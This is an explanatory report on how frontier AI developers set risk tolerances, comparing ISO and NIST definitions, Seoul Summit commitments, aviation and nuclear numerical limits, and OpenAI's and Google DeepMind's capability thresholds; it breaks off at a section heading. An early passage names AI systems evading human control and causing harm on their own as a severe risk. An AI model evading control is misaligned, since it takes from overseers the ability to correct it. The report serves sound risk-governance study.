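# Risk tolerance at frontier AI developers and how it sets the level of risk management

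## What a risk tolerance is and whose losses it counts

A risk tolerance is a limit on the probability and severity of harm that an organisation or a society will accept from an activity. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power have set such limits for decades, often as numbers. The idea has more recently been applied to frontier AI developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train some of the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer can use its risk tolerance to work out how much testing, safeguarding and review a model needs before release. Otherwise it has to decide anew for each model what counts as safe enough, when it already has reasons to want to release the model.

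In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe severe harms, such as terrorists acquiring a biological weapon with a model's help, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and, more speculatively, AI systems evading human control and causing large-scale harm on their own. They attribute much of this risk to a small number of decisions inside companies, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. Anyone who makes such a decision accepts some risk, whether or not they say so. In their example, releasing a model might raise the chance that someone with bad intentions obtains a biological weapon by 0.01%, and the company that releases it has accepted that increase. When they wrote, companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

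### The terms, applied to a chemical plant

Engineers were using most of the terms needed to discuss risk tolerance before AI developers needed them. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually cited as Guide 51, is guidance from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

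A hypothetical plant stores chlorine near a town. Its engineers estimate that, without safeguards, there would be a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a leak that kills 50 people. The severity is the 50 deaths. Guide 51 lists the parts of the probability separately: whether people are exposed (for example, by living downwind), whether the hazardous event happens (a tank ruptures), and whether people can avoid or limit the harm (by getting indoors in time).

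This starting level, before any safeguards, is the inherent risk. The company then fits double-walled tanks, gas sensors and a siren, and the estimate falls to 1 in 100,000 a year. The remaining risk is the residual risk. *Risk Management* (2022), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of the international vocabulary ISO 31073, notes that residual risk can also contain unidentified risk, so the true figure may be higher than the engineers think.

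Now suppose the company will accept at most a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of a leak this size. That limit is its risk tolerance, which some authors call a risk threshold. The inherent risk is fifty times the limit, so the plant may open only if its safeguards cut the probability at least fiftyfold. They cut it a hundredfold, which is enough.

The company could instead have limited the expected toll, which is severity multiplied by probability. For the unprotected plant, that comes to 50 × 1/1,000, or 0.05 deaths a year. But a plant that kills one worker every twenty years has the same expected toll. Anyone who thinks one disaster with 50 deaths is worse than 50 accidents with one death each needs several limits, each pairing a number of deaths with a maximum frequency. Koessler and colleagues report that this form seems to be much more common among regulators, at least where the harm is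 death.

ISO 31073 defines risk appetite, which is easily confused with tolerance, as the amount and type of risk that an organisation is willing to pursue or retain. For example, the plant's owners might have an appetite for a one in five chance of losing $20 million on a new production line because they expect to profit from it. Appetite usually concerns risks to those who take them.

A risk tolerance is one kind of risk acceptance criterion, a rule for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Other criteria need no numerical limit. For example, the law might require a company to use the best available technology, to get the consent of the people affected, or to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". That last requirement typically means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

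Another rule would tie the safeguards to the amount of chlorine on site, for example by requiring double-walled tanks above 20 tonnes. Inspectors can weigh chlorine far more easily than they can estimate the chance of a disaster. But the weight is only a stand-in for the danger, which also depends on the wind, the staff and the distance to the town.

Capability thresholds work in much the same way. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt, for example the ability to give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. This measure is imperfect too, because the risk also depends on how many people want such a weapon, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers still most often express their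 acceptance criteria as capability thresholds.

Discussions of AI risk often refer to marginal risk, which is the risk a developer's model adds to what other developers' models already impose. Similarly, if three chlorine plants already stand beside the town, the owners of a fourth may want to count only the danger that theirs adds. Some AI developers use a different baseline, such as their own previous model.

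### Tolerance in the NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, uses the concept of risk tolerance in its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that it published in 2023 and is now revising. *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's opening chapter, defines tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". NIST does not prescribe a level. It says organisations should follow any limits their regulators, sector or profession have established, and where none exist they "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves. NIST expects tolerances to differ between organisations and to change over time.

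NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists outcomes for organisations to reach. One of them, Map 1.5, is that "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Another, Govern 1.3, is that the organisation has procedures for working out "the needed level of risk management activities" from its tolerance, so it has to set that limit first.

Measure 1.3 makes consultation with outside experts and affected communities depend on the tolerance. Measure 2.6 is the closest to a pass/fail test. Under it, the organisation demonstrates before deployment that the system is safe and that its residual risk does not exceed the tolerance.

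All of this depends on a limit that NIST leaves the organisation to set. Two developers could release equally dangerous models, one with a limit a hundred times looser than the other's, and each could show that it had documented its tolerance and stayed within it. The word "reasonable" constrains the choice of limit somewhat, as does a separate instruction to cease development and deployment where "catastrophic risks are present" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. But a developer still has to decide how likely a catastrophe must be before that instruction applies, which is what a tolerance is supposed to settle. NIST acknowledges part of the difficulty. It warns that until organisations can solve the problems of specifying a tolerance, a framework like its own may be "not yet readily applicable" in some settings.

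### Losses to the company and losses to everyone else

The word "bear" is also a problem, because NIST's wording closely follows ISO's vocabulary for business risk management, which is concerned with what might happen to the organisation itself. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard known as ISO 31000, offers guidelines on "managing risk faced by organizations". The accompanying vocabulary defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the effect can be good or bad and the objectives are the organisation's.

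ISO/IEC Guide 51 starts from the people who might get hurt rather than from the company's readiness to bear a loss. It defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", and safety as freedom from any risk that is not tolerable. The guide does allow for a balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, and it calls for reviewing the tolerable level when new technology or knowledge makes further improvement affordable.

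Insurance shows how much the two meanings can differ. Suppose the owners of the chlorine plant buy a policy that pays every claim after a leak. Under ISO 31073, this is a form of risk treatment because the owners now share the risk with an insurer, which lowers their own residual risk. The tanks are the same, so the town still faces the same probability of a leak and the same 50 deaths if one happens. Ziosi and colleagues exclude such measures from their definition of mitigation in their 2026 survey of AI risk management, because transferring a risk does not reduce the harm.

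The techniques for setting a limit also differ. The same survey describes a method from the business tradition that calculates "risk bearing capacity", or how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. This calculation is useful for financial planning, but it doesn't help decide how many deaths among people outside the organisation would be acceptable.

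An AI developer's own losses can be very different from the harm its models cause to other people. A scandal over an offensive chatbot could lose a company customers and bring lawsuits without injuring anyone. An attacker who got crucial help from a model might kill thousands of people, and if investigators never traced the help, the developer might lose nothing. Even if a court held the developer liable for everything, the company could lose no more than it owns, so a disaster with damages ten times its assets would cost it the same as one that just exhausted them. A board can therefore state precisely how much financial and legal risk it will tolerate without saying what chance of mass death it will accept.

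The business standards allow a company to count losses to outsiders. Under ISO 31073, an organisation's objectives can include health and safety, and an "interested party", meaning anyone whom a decision affects, can have its own risk tolerance. A developer could make protecting the public one of its objectives and manage it under ISO 31000. But these are only definitions, and a company could count just its own losses without contradicting them.

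NIST's approach falls awkwardly between the two traditions. It counts harm to individuals, communities, society and the planet as well as to organisations, but it defines risk tolerance as the organisation's readiness to bear the risk. In a biological attack, most of the harm would fall on the victims rather than the organisation.

Koessler and colleagues avoid the confusion by excluding business risk and counting only harm to individuals, groups and society. Company documents are less explicit. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards and found that the companies tend not to state their definition of risk. The dangers these frameworks cover, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, are plainly dangers to the public. However, each company sets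 its own limit and seldom explains why it chose that level.

### The Seoul commitments

The frameworks spread after the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, where sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists all sixteen.

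The central commitment concerns risk tolerance, though it does not use the word "tolerance". In AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agree to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They agree to explain how they chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations and monitor how close a model comes to the thresholds. They also agree to develop or deploy a model further only if they assess that the residual risk would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can achieve that, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all.

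This promise was stronger than anything in the NIST framework because companies committed not to proceed past a limit set in advance. It was also voluntary and loosely worded. A company may define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. The phrase "would be deemed intolerable" also doesn't specify who decides. The companies are to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but the text does not give anyone outside the company the final decision. The UK government reported that governments at the same summit had separately agreed, for the first time, to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI.

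Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a safety framework in 2023, before the Seoul summit turned the practice of a few companies into a general expectation. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai added their names to the summit's commitments in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), and twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of that year (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*). *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list from the evaluation organisation METR, includes six companies that had agreed to the commitments but not yet published a framework, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The frameworks have gained some legal weight, since new legislation increasingly builds them into reporting requirements.

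The commitments thus left open what form the limit should take and who should set it. There are four main positions. Some people want a numerical limit on harm, like those other dangerous industries use. Others would rely on capability thresholds, arguing that testers can measure what a model can do more reliably than anyone can estimate the harm it will cause. A third position is that a risk is acceptable if the benefits outweigh it, or if competitors' models already impose much the same danger. The fourth is that governments and the public should make the decision, not developers. A person can hold more than one of these positions. Koessler and colleagues, for example, would have companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use numerical limits to help set them, but they regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to define those limits.

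## The case for a numerical limit on harm

SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies on their risk management, wants AI developers to state their risk tolerances as numbers, as aviation and nuclear regulators often do. Its researchers argue that developers already have such limits, whether or not they have written them down.

*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes a typical conversation about whether a set of Anthropic's safeguards is strong enough for the models it covers. One person thinks not, because an attack that kills more than a million people would still be quite likely. The other puts the chance at about 5% and considers that acceptable, since it would be hard to get much lower and holding back seems at least as risky. Testing the model can help them estimate the probability, but it can't show whether a 5% chance of a million deaths is acceptable.

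On this view, a company that sets a capability threshold has chosen a risk tolerance without stating it. Outsiders can't tell whether the company would accept a 1 in 20 chance of disaster or only a 1 in 20,000 chance, so they have no number to dispute. SaferAI's full proposal, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), warns that without a defined tolerance, the risk may keep rising as models become more capable and safeguards fall behind.

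### Two ways to write the limit

In the long term, Campos and colleagues want both the probability and the severity to be numbers. Their template is "less than X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year", and a fictional example elsewhere in the proposal uses 1% and $500 million. They suggest measuring severity by economic damage for cyberattacks and by casualties for biological attacks.

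They describe such a limit as the product of probability and severity, but their template gives the two numbers as a pair, and these rules differ, as they did for the chlorine plant. A cap of $5 million a year on the expected loss would permit a 1% chance of losing $500 million, but also a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $500 billion. Under a single pair, such as a 1% limit on the chance of losing $500 million or more, a company could still run a 0.9% chance of a loss of any size. A developer whose models could cause very large losses therefore needs several pairs, with lower maximum probabilities for larger losses.

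For the short term, Campos and colleagues would accept a limit that puts a number only on the probability and describes the harm in words. Their example allows at most a 10% chance each year that a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, helps someone damage critical infrastructure. This form is easier to write because nobody has to quantify the harm. But "damage critical infrastructure" could mean one broken pump at a waterworks or a month without electricity across a country, and people would presumably accept very different odds for the two. The example is only meant to illustrate the form. It would be loose as an actual limit, since a 10% chance each year adds up to a 65% chance over ten years.

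### Where the existing numbers came from

Campos and colleagues take their main precedent from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which they describe as limiting catastrophic accidents to less than one per billion flight hours. At that limit, an aircraft flying continuously would have one catastrophic accident every 114,155 years on average.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) applies the one-in-a-billion limit to each catastrophic failure condition rather than to accidents as a whole. A catastrophic failure condition is one particular way that an aircraft's systems could fail and kill several people, normally destroying the aircraft. The FAA states that its figures are not accident-rate goals.

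British regulators worked out the one-in-a-billion figure for Concorde and the airworthiness rules that followed it. In the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused 10% of them. They concluded that accidents from this cause should happen less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up every possible failure to check this proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, or one per billion hours. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, would have three times the allowed total. The FAA has kept the values because aircraft designed under them and the FAA's other rules have been acceptably safe in service.

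Less severe failures have looser limits. If a failure could kill or seriously injure a small number of passengers, the limit is about one per 10 million flight hours. If it could cause only injuries, the limit is about one per 100,000.

The UK's nuclear limits came out of a public inquiry into a proposed reactor, Sizewell B. In 1986 the inquiry's inspector recommended that the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). It started from the highest risk of death that large groups of British workers ordinarily accepted, which was about 1 in 1,000 a year, excluding a few exceptional groups such as fishermen and divers. HSE decided that members of the public should face at most a tenth of that risk, or 1 in 10,000 a year, from any large industrial plant. This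 was also the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

HSE also set a lower figure of 1 in a million a year, about the same as the risk of electrocution at home. It judged that a risk that small does not change people's ordinary behaviour, provided there is some benefit and someone takes proper precautions. Between the two figures, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations.

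Each of these figures is one person's chance of dying in a year because of one plant. Koessler and colleagues give the unit as "per plant-year", and Ziosi and colleagues repeat it, which could suggest a limit on the chance that a plant kills anyone. Suppose 10,000 people live near a reactor and each has a 1 in a million chance of dying from it each year. Each person's risk is at HSE's lower figure, but the plant would kill one person a century on average. As a limit on the whole plant, even the upper figure of 1 in 10,000 a year would be a hundred times lower than that rate.

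American regulators had no way to quantify the safety of nuclear reactors until 1975, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They relied instead on cautious assumptions about hypothetical accidents. In 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the commission's advisory committee drafted trial limits, partly by comparing nuclear power with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated. For the same amount of nuclear electricity, the committee proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than 2.

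The final goals, which the commission published in 1986, set the acceptable risk from reactors relative to everyday dangers. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from reactor accidents should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents that Americans generally face. If those other accidents killed 1 in 2,000 people a year, for example, the limit for reactors would be 1 in 2 million. A second goal applies the same percentage to deaths from cancer. The NRC issued the goals as a policy statement rather than a regulation, although they have influenced its regulatory decisions.

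These regulators looked at risks that people already lived with and asked for something similar or better, rather than calculating an ideal level of safety. Koessler and colleagues found that most other regulators seem to have copied existing limits. Many have ended up with the same limit on risk to an individual, 1 in a million a year.

If an AI developer copied that figure too, a 1 in a million chance each year that AI kills everyone on Earth would be broadly acceptable by HSE's standard for individuals, because each person's chance of dying that way would be 1 in a million. It would be acceptable even though the expected toll would be about 8,000 deaths a year. HSE cautioned that the risk to an individual is not an adequate measure of the total risk, because the number of people at risk also matters.

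### Limits for disasters of different sizes

Regulators handle this problem with societal risk limits, which apply to single events that kill groups of people. They often show these limits on an F–N diagram. The horizontal axis is a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis is the frequency, F, of events that kill N or more people. Both axes usually rise in factors of ten. The regulator draws a limit line, engineers plot a curve for their plant, and the plant passes if its curve stays below the line for every number of deaths.

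The line's slope determines how much rarer a bigger disaster has to be. If the limit at 1,000 deaths is F₁₀₀₀, a straight line on this diagram has the formula

F(N) = F₁₀₀₀ × (1,000 / N)^s

where s is 1 for a slope of −1 and 2 for a slope of −2. Suppose the limit at 1,000 deaths is 1 in 10,000 a year. The two slopes then give the following limits:

| Deaths in one event | Yearly limit, slope −1 | Yearly limit, slope −2 |
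|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 80 billion | 1 in 640 quadrillion |

With a slope of −1, a disaster that kills a thousand times as many people must be a thousand times rarer. Deaths multiplied by frequency come to 0.1 a year everywhere on the line. A regulator who draws this line treats one disaster with a million deaths as exactly as bad as a thousand disasters with a thousand deaths each. With a slope of −2, the larger disaster must be a million times rarer, so the regulator treats it as a thousand times worse than the thousand smaller ones together.

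How steep the line should be is an ethical choice. A country that loses a thousand people still has its hospitals, courts and food supply, while a million deaths might cripple some of these and harm the survivors for decades. That is a reason for a steeper line. But each victim loses as much in a small accident as in a large one, and money that a company spends on making rare disasters even rarer might save more lives if spent on preventing common accidents.

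The US advisory committee chose only a slightly steeper line in 1980. According to the NRC history, it gave early deaths a "risk aversion coefficient" of 1.2 to encourage designers to reduce the potential for catastrophe. The coefficient is applied as an exponent, so an accident with 1,000 early deaths counts as about 4,000. This is equivalent to a slope of −1.2, which would set the limit for a million deaths at about 1 in 40 million.

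Regulators disagree about how often an accident with 1,000 deaths is acceptable. In a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable frequency ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. The UK's Health and Safety Commission set the highest, for the transport of dangerous substances, and treated 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable. The Swiss environment office set the lowest, for fixed installations and tunnels, and treated 1 in a billion as unacceptable. Campos and colleagues would require AI developers to justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries, but for accidents of this size those norms differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

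The bottom row of the table would hardly matter for a chemical plant, but some people fear that AI could cause human extinction. Even the gentler slope would limit that risk to 1 in 80 billion a year, and it is hard to imagine how a developer could show it had met such a limit. A regulator could relax the limit for the largest disasters, perhaps to 1 in a million a year for extinction. But it would then accept an expected toll of 8,000 deaths a year from extinction and only 0.1 from disasters that kill a thousand people. Being so much more lenient about the worst outcome would be hard to justify.

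### What a stated number would change

Koessler and colleagues give five reasons for having such limits, most of them with caveats.

Their main argument is that a risk limit addresses the harm itself, particularly harm to people outside the company. A capability threshold may lead a company to restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability thresholds mostly capture whether a harm is possible and often neglect how likely it is, which makes the matching safeguards harder to justify. A limit on harm avoids this problem, but it will reflect public concern only if the public would accept the number.

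A common unit also helps a company spend its safety budget consistently. Suppose a company has unknowingly set its capability thresholds so that each year there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people and a 1 in 100 chance of an equally deadly cyberattack. Another million dollars would probably save more lives if spent on preventing cyberattacks, but the company can't see this until it expresses both risks in the same terms. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates would reveal the imbalance even without a limit.

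Campos and colleagues extend the idea of a common unit by treating the tolerance as a "budget" of risk that a developer can divide among capabilities. A company that wanted to improve its model's coding could accept more risk from cyberattacks and less from other dangers. US rocket launches offer a precedent for pooling risks. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three, which is about the same total. The change was meant to simplify licensing, but it also allows a launch with very little toxic risk to have somewhat more risk from debris.

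A limit makes an estimate more useful by forcing a decision. A company with no limit can calculate that a model has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a disaster, publish the figure and release the model anyway. If it has committed to a limit of 1 in 10,000, it has to halve the risk before release.

The company also has to set the limit before it has a finished model it wants to release. However, Koessler and colleagues recognise that a fixed limit can tempt managers to adjust the risk estimate instead. Managers who can no longer accept a risk of 1 in 5,000 may look for an assumption that lowers the estimate to 1 in 10,000. One remedy they suggest is to split the estimate among several assessors. For a biological attack, one person might estimate how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it, so that neither can easily control the overall estimate.

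Finally, a regulator that sets a limit on harm does not have to specify the safeguards. Companies can look for cheaper or more effective ones, and the rule does not lock in a technique that might be obsolete in two years. SaferAI's essay claims that this makes the regulator's job easier. That seems true of writing the rule, but enforcing it would be harder. An inspector can see whether a company has installed a required filter, but to check a claim that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, the regulator would have to examine the whole estimate. Koessler and colleagues think it might even need to produce its own.

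### How far the comparison with aircraft and reactors holds

The aviation figure started from a known accident rate, and regulators could watch aircraft in service to see whether the resulting designs were safe. AI developers have little such experience with catastrophes. Nuclear power is a closer parallel, since its regulators were setting limits for accidents that had rarely or never happened. In its essay, SaferAI acknowledges that the early nuclear estimates were poor, but says that producing them led experts to publish their methods, invite criticism and learn how reactors might fail. SaferAI expects AI estimates to improve in the same way, though whether they can become reliable enough to enforce a limit is disputed.

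Even in aviation, numerical limits cover only some hazards. The FAA intends them for hazards that are "statistically controllable", such as equipment that wears out at a known rate. It does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on errors by pilots or mechanics. It exempts emergency lighting and some other evacuation equipment and requires particular design features instead, because so many things can lead to an evacuation that nobody can determine the probability. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, it accepts a disciplined development process, with more rigour where a failure would be worse.

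The FAA requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, even if the design meets the numerical limit. With rare exceptions, it will not accept a calculation that such a failure is too unlikely to matter.

This weakens the analogy, because the main AI risks come from human attackers and from software that its own developers do not fully understand, and the FAA does not use numbers for similar hazards. Nuclear regulators have been more willing to use them. HSE concluded that good design could keep human error and other factors that are hard to quantify from raising the probability of a large release more than tenfold, and it made some allowance for these factors when comparing reactors with its limits. But the American advisory committee proposed a goal of only 1 in 10,000 a year for a large-scale fuel melt at each reactor. According to the NRC history, it thought sabotage, earthquakes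 and multiple failures would make it difficult to prove a much lower frequency with great confidence. Meeting the table's limit for a million deaths on the steeper line, 1 in 10 billion, would require proving a frequency a million times lower than the committee's goal.

These precedents therefore support combining a numerical limit with other rules more than they support using a limit alone. For example, an AI developer might have to keep its estimated risk below a set number and also show that the failure of any single safeguard would not leave an attacker with a usable weapon.

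Accidents in the older industries also have natural bounds. An airliner can kill the people on board and some on the ground, so the FAA can use one top category for accidents that kill anywhere from a few people to several hundred. HSE's reference case for a reactor accident would eventually kill between 100 and 1,000 people, though HSE allowed that much larger accidents were possible. The NRC's early goals for societal risk covered people within 50 miles of the plant. Koessler and colleagues think an AI limit may have to count harm anywhere in the world, because developers offer their models globally and a cyberattack can reach any connected system. For AI, a single top category like the FAA's would group a disaster that killed a thousand people with one that killed a billion.

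### Per model, per company or per industry

A limit on the probability of harm also needs a unit of exposure. Aviation uses the flight hour, because each extra hour in the air adds roughly the same risk. The nearest equivalent for AI might be a query, but a billion questions about homework may add no risk of catastrophe while one conversation with a capable terrorist adds a lot. The total risk permitted would also grow with use. At a billion queries a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion queries would permit an average of one catastrophe a day.

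A limit per model would suit companies because they usually decide on releases one model at a time. But a company that released six models a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, would impose a total risk of about 6 in 10,000. It could also raise its allowance by dividing one system into several models.

A yearly limit for the whole company would prevent this. Koessler and colleagues note that twelve months would match the business cycle, but that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so an attack could come after the period had ended. The limit could instead cover all future harm from a year's decisions, but the company would then have to predict much further ahead what people might do with its models.

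Only an industry-wide limit caps the public's total risk. Campos and colleagues seem to have this in mind when they define risk tolerance as the "aggregate level of risk" that society will accept from AI systems. But without regulation, they ask each developer to set its own tolerance, and these individual limits can add up to far more risk than anyone intended.

Suppose society will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the industry causes a disaster with 1,000 deaths. If the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments split that risk equally, each is allowed 1 in 160,000. When four more companies joined, each share would have fallen to 1 in 200,000, and the original sixteen would have had to cut their risk by a fifth just because others had signed. If each of the twenty had instead adopted the full 1 in 10,000, the public could have faced a risk of about 1 in 500.

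Equal shares also make little sense when some companies train far more dangerous models than others. Shares based on sales or computing power would give the largest developers the largest risk allowances, but would entitle them to impose more risk as they grew. If shares depended on benefits, somebody would have to compare the benefits of one company's medical research with those of another's coding tools.

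The arithmetic also assumes that each company's risk is separate. If a terrorist could get the same help from any of five models, withdrawing one would not prevent an attack. Koessler and colleagues suggest that harm should count towards a limit only if it would not have happened without the model. Under that test, each of the five developers could report that it had added no risk, even if an attack would have been impossible had none of the models existed.

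In 1988, Britain's nuclear regulator, HSE, concluded that one considerable accident in 10,000 years would be just tolerable from an entire programme of modern reactors. By 1992 it had dropped this industry-wide limit and preferred to limit the risk of a major event at any one plant, because it did not know how risky future designs would be, decisions about new stations would come one at a time, and competing utilities might propose them. HSE still believed there was a maximum number of reactors the country could tolerate, but found it difficult or impossible to say what that number was. Its calculations also left out France's many reactors, although an accident at some of them could have affected southern Britain.

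## The case for capability thresholds

A developer can learn a good deal about what its model can do even if it cannot say how likely a disaster is. Testers can ask the model to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure, compare its answers with an expert's and repeat the test on the next model. Nobody can similarly test whether terrorists will use the model to kill a thousand people next year, because a developer can observe very little about the terrorists or how well society has prepared for them.

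Koessler and colleagues regard a limit on risk as the ideal, but accept that capabilities are easier to evaluate. They also consider training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers can measure compute easily and forecast it before training starts, but it is a very imperfect guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues consider capabilities a better one. They would use compute only as a first filter, as the EU's AI Act does by placing extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

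A capability threshold also lets staff prepare a safeguard before they need it. If a company decides in advance what protection it will require once a model can help a novice make a known pathogen, engineers can start building that protection before models can do this. In June 2025, as its models approached its biology threshold, OpenAI outlined how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding testing and adding security controls. A team with only a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 must first work out which safeguards would meet it.

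### How OpenAI's framework works

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company was still applying the existing thresholds in September, when it released the model GPT-6 Astra.

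OpenAI first decides which dangers to track. It tracks a danger only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. People must not have been able to cause the harm with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI must also be able to measure the relevant ability.

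For each kind of ability, OpenAI staff describe how a model could lead to severe harm and set two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model that reaches the Critical threshold could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place even while developing it.

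| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
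| Self-improvement | Is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, for example by sustaining five times the 2024 rate of progress for several months |

Before release, testers run automated evaluations. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, they use a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests and give it the best available supporting software. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from forming the idea to releasing the agent. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would indicate a model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

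An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can ask for deeper studies, such as laboratory trials by outside evaluators. It weighs all the evidence to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, so a high score does not automatically count as crossing one.

If the model has crossed a capability threshold, staff list the ways it could cause severe harm and match each to one or more safeguards. They decide how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and how effective it must be. The group then assesses the residual risk and recommends whether to proceed. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks", and can do so without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

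The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm", but OpenAI does not state what probability of harm would meet this standard. In May 2026 it published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The *Frontier Governance Framework* permits release if residual risk falls "within acceptable levels, taking into account appropriate safety margins". As one such margin, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

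OpenAI's safeguards are much better specified for the High threshold than for Critical. For High, OpenAI lists required security practices and gives examples of protections against misuse. For Critical, the 2025 framework tells staff to halt further development until they have specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model, for cybersecurity, in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. It released Astra two days later, after it "significantly strengthened" its protections against harmful cyber actions, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). If a framework has no safeguard ready for a threshold, the company has to decide what is adequate when it may already have a model it wants to release, and so loses one of the main advantages of setting the threshold in advance.

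### Google DeepMind's two levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* follows a similar sequence, in which staff identify risks, assess the inherent risk and then work on mitigation. Its main thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. When it introduced version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) described an assessment process that included "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". That wording commits the company to making a decision about residual risk but does not specify how much risk would be acceptable.

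Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, dated 17 April 2026, added a lower set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, these trigger proportionate assessment and mitigation when a risk becomes significant but the model has not yet reached a Critical Capability Level. The company also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced groups other than governments.

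Adding a lower threshold is useful because danger increases gradually with capability. With a single threshold, a small difference in test scores could decide whether a model has extensive safeguards or none. Google DeepMind had already stated that it applies some safeguards before models reach its critical capability levels.

### How companies choose which risks to include

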